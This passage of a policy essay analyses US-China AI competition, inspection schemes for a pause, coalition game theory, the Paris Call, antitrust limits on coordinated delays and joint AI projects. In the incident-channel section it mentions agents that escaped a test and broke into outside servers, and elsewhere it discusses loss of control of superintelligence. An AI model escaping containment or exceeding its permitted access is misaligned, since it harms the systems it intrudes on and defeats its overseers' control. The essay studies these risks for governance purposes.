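Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states should make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war, and should build data centers far from cities. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary. As a precedent for preventive action, they mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But the United States didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. This suggests that a government may seriously consider sabotage and still let its rival proceed.

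AI companies' conduct also makes it hard to believe that MAIM is already in force. OpenAI has published its target date for an automated AI researcher, which it probably would have kept secret if it expected foreign sabotage to follow. The threat of sabotage may become real later, when governments are more frightened, but deterrence would then depend on their becoming frightened before the last few weeks of the race.

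### What an agreement would need

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it. This objection is hard to reconcile with the paper's own proposal that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. If a project is visible enough to sabotage, inspectors should be able to see it too. Deterrence adds a punishment for cheating, but a treaty could use the same one. The disagreement is therefore about whether governments would carry out that punishment.

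An agreement would require that each country can detect the other's breaches, has enough time to respond to them, and gains from the agreement. Roussel and colleagues, among others, find that the danger would also have to be large enough that neither country wants to race alone.

Detection would probably start with chips, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a license for every sale and transfer, and tamper-evident cameras to confirm that the chips stay where their owners say they are. A chip could also calculate its own position from the time signals take to reach it from several landmarks. The result is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, but that is usually enough to identify the country. Satellites could look for undeclared data centers.

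These methods were meant mainly to stop smuggling and would provide only part of the verification a treaty needs. They locate a chip but don't reveal what it is computing. China would also have little reason to trust security software written in America, and the United States would have no such software on chips that China designed. This kind of verification becomes less useful as the United States pushes China to make more of its own chips.

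The faster a cheater could catch up, the better the inspections must be. Suppose a monthly inspection has a 30% chance of finding a secret project, and the honest side needs two months to restart its own research. In Gan's model of a pause, a cheating follower at first needs 12 months to catch up, which leaves time for ten inspections and a 97% chance of finding the project. Two years later, it needs only 5.7 months, which leaves time for three inspections and a 66% chance. To keep that chance from falling, inspectors would have to visit more often every year, or the agreement would have to cap the number of chips.

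It is less obvious that both sides would gain. In this example, the payoffs are still 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for a disaster, and the United States wins a race 70% of the time. Under an agreement, both countries pause until AI is safe and then finish the race. America's chance of winning stays at 70% if the pause preserves its lead, but rises to 90% if chip controls weaken China during the pause.

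| China's expected payoff | Risk of losing control 2% | 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Race now | −5.7 | −21.2 |
| Pause that preserves the American lead | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Pause that widens it | −8.0 | −8.0 |

If China saw a 20% risk, it would accept either pause, even though it would expect to lose the race afterward. If it saw only a 2% risk, it would accept the pause that preserved America's lead and refuse the one that widened it. In that case the two sides could still agree to a pause that left America's chance of winning below about 79%. This might mean relaxing some of the chip controls, which Washington could offer in exchange for inspections. Washington would probably want to make the exchange in stages, because China could keep the chips even if it later stopped allowing inspections.

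### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi took a much smaller step at their three-day summit in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

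The two governments' announcements match closely. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the main difference is that the American version uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Both terms mean AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems far smarter than people. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

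Before the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release. The leaders then agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance reports that they also discussed superintelligence, without going into what it means. Neither meeting settled the dispute over chips, which *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists among the big remaining disagreements. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

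The incident channel could still prevent a war. Suppose a swarm of American agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in the summer, but broke into Chinese servers instead of Hugging Face's. Beijing would have to decide quickly whether this was an accident or an attack. A warning from Washington would be most convincing if it arrived before China had noticed the break-in, because an attacker would want to keep the advantage of surprise.

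It is unclear whether the channel would work that fast. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government can send a warning only if it knows about the accident, so the channel also depends on companies reporting their failures promptly.

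### Cooperation without a slowdown

Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that this narrow kind of cooperation is the right goal for now. They see a prisoner's dilemma in which Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing fears that slowing down would leave it further behind. But they argue that the United States can cooperate on safety without having to trust China, share its best models or slow its own development. Both countries want to contain an AI-enabled cyber incident before it spreads through the software and supply chains they share.

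This kind of cooperation requires a much less demanding agreement than a pause does. If China learns from an American test how to keep its agents from escaping, the United States is safer even if China shares nothing in return. Cheating brings little advantage, so inspectors are less necessary. The exceptions are methods that also make a model more capable, and reports that reveal how advanced a lab is. Zhang and Du note that a lab that discloses a failure bears the burden itself and may show attackers where it is vulnerable. In Ding's model, a warning can also lead a rival to speed up.

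Shared safety methods could also make a pause less likely. In the earlier example, mutual restraint is possible only if the chance of losing control is above 10%. Suppose that shared methods cut the chance from 12% to 8%. This is a clear improvement if the two countries were going to race anyway, but it could make things worse if they had been close to agreeing on a pause, because each would now prefer to build regardless of what the other did. Trump has rejected global regulation and a new American chip rule is in force, so the two countries do not look close to a pause, and the safer methods are probably worth having.

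## Coalitions of states and companies

As the United States and China compete, each has companies and partners that could help it, stay out or change sides. With three or more players, some can combine against the rest, which changes both who wins and who bears the danger.

### Dividing a prize

Suppose A, B and C compete for a prize worth 1, and any two of them can take it and divide it as they like. A and B agree to take half each. C, who would get nothing, offers B 0.6 and keeps 0.4, so B switches. A then offers C 0.5, and C leaves B. This can go on forever, because in any division somebody has a positive share, so the other two together have less than 1 and could both gain by taking the whole prize. Even equal thirds are unstable, because any two players could take half each.

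John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analyzed this game in 1944, in the book that founded game theory. An alliance in this game lasts only if trust, a penalty for leaving, or something else makes its members turn down better offers. B might also refuse C's offer of 0.6 out of caution, since C could drop B as soon as A made a better offer.

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that if politics is zero-sum and everyone knows what it takes to win, coalitions will be just large enough to win. Suppose any three of five states can take 10 from each state they leave out. A coalition of three gets 20, or about 6.7 each. A coalition of four gets only 10, or 2.5 each, and a coalition of all five gets nothing. Riker expected larger coalitions when leaders were unsure how much support they needed, because extra members would protect them against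 falling short.

The main criticism of Riker's argument is that politics is seldom zero-sum. Parties care about what a government does as well as who sits in it, so they may welcome a partner they don't need, or support a government without joining it. In Western Europe between 1945 and 1987, about a third of governments had no majority in parliament, and about a fifth had more parties than they needed for one. The argument fits AI best where the winners' gains come from the losers, as with military dominance, and fits badly for new medicines, which one country can use without taking them from another.

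### Containing a danger

A coalition that wants to prevent a disaster has to include everyone who could cause it. If three states each run an independent 10% risk of losing control of a superintelligence, the total risk is about 27%. If two of them agreed to stop and kept their promise, the third state's 10% risk would remain.

Joining such a coalition is voluntary, and outsiders benefit from it without contributing. Economists have studied this problem in climate agreements. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes the usual test of whether an agreement will last, which is that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

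In a simple example, ten identical countries choose how many units of precaution to take. Each unit adds 1 to every country's payoff, and taking *q* units subtracts *q*²/2 from the payoff of the country that takes them. A country acting alone takes one unit. In a coalition of *k* countries, each member takes *k* units, because it counts the benefit to all *k* members.

| Members | Each member's payoff | Each outsider's payoff |
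|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

If all ten countries cooperate, each gets 50, but a country that left the coalition would get 81.5 because the other nine would still take nine units each. Members keep leaving until three remain.

Free riding should be less of a problem in an agreement to stop building superintelligence, because so few states could build it. If the United States left, China would probably stop complying too, so the United States could not expect to leave and still benefit from China's restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China, since it could not work without both. They would be the first members of a governing council, which would stay small so that it could respond quickly.

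### A bloc of democracies

Amodei proposed a different kind of coalition in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would secure their supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use their lead to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported them. Amodei hoped that even the bloc's main adversaries would eventually prefer this offer to further competition. This "entente" combines both kinds of gain, since its military lead depends on keeping rivals out while its economic benefits can grow with every new member.

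America's allies would add little computing power to a coalition. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), the United States had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries combined. Pooling the G7's chips would have raised the American advantage over China only from 4.7 to 5.0 times. The allies matter more for what they can refuse to sell. Without the Netherlands, for example, the coalition could not keep ASML's chipmaking machines out of China.

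The physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests. He mainly objects that the bloc could beat China and still lose control of the AI it had built. He would rather have governments limit AI to tools that people can control. Rendall and colleagues add that at most one side can win a race to superintelligence, and that side may not be the United States.

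Amodei's later call for a slower pace answers part of Tegmark's objection if the bloc uses its lead for safety. But the three-player game gives a reason to doubt that it would, because a member that wanted to go faster could threaten to leave.

### Smaller powers acting together

Countries without a leading AI developer face what Abecassis and colleagues describe as a choice between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy their data, change the terms or cut them off. If they don't, they may fall behind economically and militarily.

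In June 2026, US allies learned how suddenly they could lose access to American AI when the US government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 because of cybersecurity worries at home. The controls lasted 18 days, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that Washington hadn't seriously considered the effect on its allies.

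Abecassis and colleagues want these countries to build frontier models together, much as European countries built Airbus. The partners would pool chips, data and researchers. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but the project would have to hire many of them away from American employers.

The cost is hard to estimate. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028. Leicht puts the whole project at roughly $500 billion over four years, more than half of it for chips and data centers. Leicht's figure is much higher partly because a lab needs computing power for experiments and its own AI agents, as well as for training the final model.

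Leicht thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia could start such a project, but doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they rely so heavily on American security guarantees. Washington could also lure members away by offering them data centers and exemptions from export controls, as C outbids A for B in the three-player game. Leicht proposes that members commit most of their resources in a form that a defector can't take back.

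The game shows how large that commitment has to be. Suppose A and B agree to take half each, and each puts down a deposit of 0.3 that it forfeits by leaving. C can still win B over by offering more than 0.8 and keeping the rest. To rule out every offer, the deposit must be at least 0.5, which is as much as B's whole share. Leicht expects some readers to treat the $500 billion plan as a blueprint and others as proof that it would never work.

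Chatham House, a London think tank, thinks the most coherent course for many middle powers is to do the opposite and commit fully to one superpower in return for guaranteed access and lower costs. The Fable 5 shutdown casts doubt on how much such a guarantee is worth.

The research group Forethought discusses a bargain in which allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps supplying frontier AI. The United States might break the bargain once superintelligence had made it strong enough to do without its allies. Forethought suggests that the allies could demand kill switches, which would let them destroy American data centers if the United States cut them off. This would be a measure for a late stage, when governments fully understood the stakes, but by then the allies might have too little leverage to get it. They would do better to demand firm guarantees while the United States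 still needs their chips and equipment.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six signatory states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the list but omits one company, Sakana AI.

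*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta had already agreed to outside audits in the White House Accord, so they did not reject all outside checks.

The developers promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The signatories also promised to develop common tests, publish results that aren't sensitive, and share warnings of serious incidents, but they set no common limit on risk.

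A promise to slow down would have achieved little without the United States and China. Sharing warnings is more useful than slowing down in a partial coalition, because members can learn from each other even if outsiders stay silent. Anthropic and OpenAI are also among the developers most likely to have something to report. But the signatories promised to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, so an American lab's promise may be no stricter than American rules.

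### Companies and their governments

A company and its government can also form a coalition. The government can offer contracts, permits for power plants, and export controls that hold back foreign rivals. The company can offer military tools, tax revenue and an early look at its models. Just Security reports that a recent executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review before developers release new frontier models, and that the government had earlier considered 90 days.

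The more a government needs a company, the harder the company is to punish. Suppose a company breaks a safety rule, and the expected harm to the public is 10 units. If the army can switch to another supplier, suspending the company's model does the government only 2 units of harm, so it enforces the rule. If the army relies on this model alone, suspension does 20 units of harm, and the government lets the violation pass. A company that expects this has little reason to obey the rule. Keeping a second supplier therefore helps oversight even if the army never uses it.

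The wider economy can create the same problem. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), investors' expectations about AI now affect roughly 40% of the American stock market. If a slowdown halved the value of those shares, the whole market would fall by about 20%, which few governments would risk before an election.

The Fable 5 shutdown shows that Washington could still act against a leading developer in June 2026. Other American companies sold comparable models, which may have helped. Leicht expects the government to take equity stakes in AI companies and tie them more closely to its intelligence agencies. Part-ownership could let officials see more of what a lab is doing, but the government would then profit from the releases it had to judge.

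### Safety agreement or cartel

A cartel limits output to keep prices high. Companies that agree to delay their next models also limit output, so a safety agreement can look like a cartel. Suppose a joint delay deprives customers of benefits worth 10 and saves the companies 4. The delay is worthwhile if it prevents an expected public harm of 30, but not if it prevents one of only 2. The companies gain 4 either way, so their willingness to sign doesn't show whether the delay is worthwhile.

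American law bans agreements in restraint of trade under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn certain kinds automatically, including plain limits on output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, compares three ways to pause:

- A lab that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so it runs little legal risk.
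- Labs could each sign a contract with the same auditor, whose tests would trigger pauses. This is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products.
- Labs that promise each other to pause risk automatic condemnation.

Inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause credible, but they would also help to prove that an illegal agreement existed, so the most effective kind of pause is also the riskiest legally. A court might not accept safety as a defense either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead notes that most of the legal risk would disappear if Congress ordered the pause, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

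Article 101(1) of the treaty that governs European Union competition law contains a similar ban, which *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) applies to cooperation on AI. Article 101(3) exempts some agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefits, so an agreement to slow progress may not easily qualify.

The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, would ask whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers by limiting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. This test works well for shared safety research. But a pause limits output and innovation on purpose, and most of the people it protects may not be customers.

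American companies share some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its director testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation. In July 2026, a bipartisan group of two senators and two representatives introduced a bill to protect cooperation on serious AI risks, including coordinated delays. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a delay and prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. The department could still ask a court to stop them. The Just Security article, whose writers' institute advised the sponsors on the bill, says these conditions make abuse highly unlikely. The requirement to act only for safety might be hard to meet, though, since a delay can also save a company money.

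Critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Madhavi Singh warns that even Project Glasswing, a consortium in which Anthropic lets selected companies use Claude Mythos to find and fix security flaws, could become a front for a cartel. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, says that testing and audits would slow competitors more than the leaders.

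Liu is right about fixed costs. A $50 million audit would cost less than 0.1% of Anthropic's $65 billion annual revenue, but half the revenue of a startup that brings in $100 million a year. A rule could exempt developers that use little computing power, but it would still burden a company just behind the leaders. That company is the most likely to challenge them, and its models may also be dangerous.

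If every lab stops on the same day, the leader keeps its lead, but if every lab may advance to a fixed level of capability, the others can catch up while the leader waits. A leader that proposes a limit on capability is therefore giving up more than one that proposes a common stopping date, so its offer is better evidence that it cares about safety.

### Power inside the winning coalition

Riker thought a coalition with nobody left to defeat would break up, and cited the alliances that beat Napoleon and won the two world wars. A bloc that won a decisive lead in AI would also have to divide what it had won. The three-player game would begin again among its members, but the member that held the models and data centers might no longer need a partner. Rendall and colleagues write that such a lead could replace anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with a hierarchy. If America held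 that lead, its allies would be under the hierarchy along with its rivals.

Citizens could lose their leverage in the same way. If a government needs 70 of its 100 officials to carry out an illegal order, any 31 can block it by refusing. If AI does most of the work and the government needs only 10 officials, 91 have to refuse. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable, and *The Manhattan Trap* lists a takeover from within as one of the dangers of racing.

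Dafoe compares controlling AI with the older problem of controlling armies, companies and political parties, which societies have only partly solved. He expects the two problems to merge as AI gives some of these groups more power. A democratic bloc would start with courts and elections that an authoritarian one lacks, which is a good reason to prefer it. But those checks developed in states whose leaders needed other people's cooperation, and they might not survive if AI removed that need.

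### One joint project

Countries could instead build advanced AI together in a single project. If the project included every capable state, it would have no rival to race against, and it could bring the best safety researchers together. It could also divide control among its members. Suppose five states run the project, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting a government that would misuse the AI. If one state had sole control, the risk of misuse would be 10%. If any use required the consent of three states, the risk would be about 0.9%, and if it required four, about 0.05%.

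These figures are too optimistic, because governments do not go bad independently of one another. Three members might agree to use the AI against the other two, as in Riker's argument. Requiring unanimous consent would prevent this, but would let one member block every beneficial use until it got its way. A better rule might let any member stop the AI but require four to approve a new use, although the power to stop it would still give each member leverage.

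A single project also has a single point of failure. Separate labs make different mistakes, and one can find a danger that another has overlooked, but few people outside a joint project would have enough expertise to check its work. A thief or rogue insider would also need to compromise only one organization. Like a merger of labs, a joint project could speed up development.

The hardest question for a coalition is who should be a member. A joint project of democracies would still be racing China, and China would have even more reason to catch up or to sabotage the project. If China joined, it and the United States, each the other's main rival, would have to share their best technology, and either could leave with what it had learned.

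The draft agreement led by the United States and China avoids some of these problems. Its members would cooperate to prevent superintelligence rather than build it, so nobody would hold the power that a joint project creates. But two governments would be policing AI research everywhere, and other states might accept that only in return for seats on the council.
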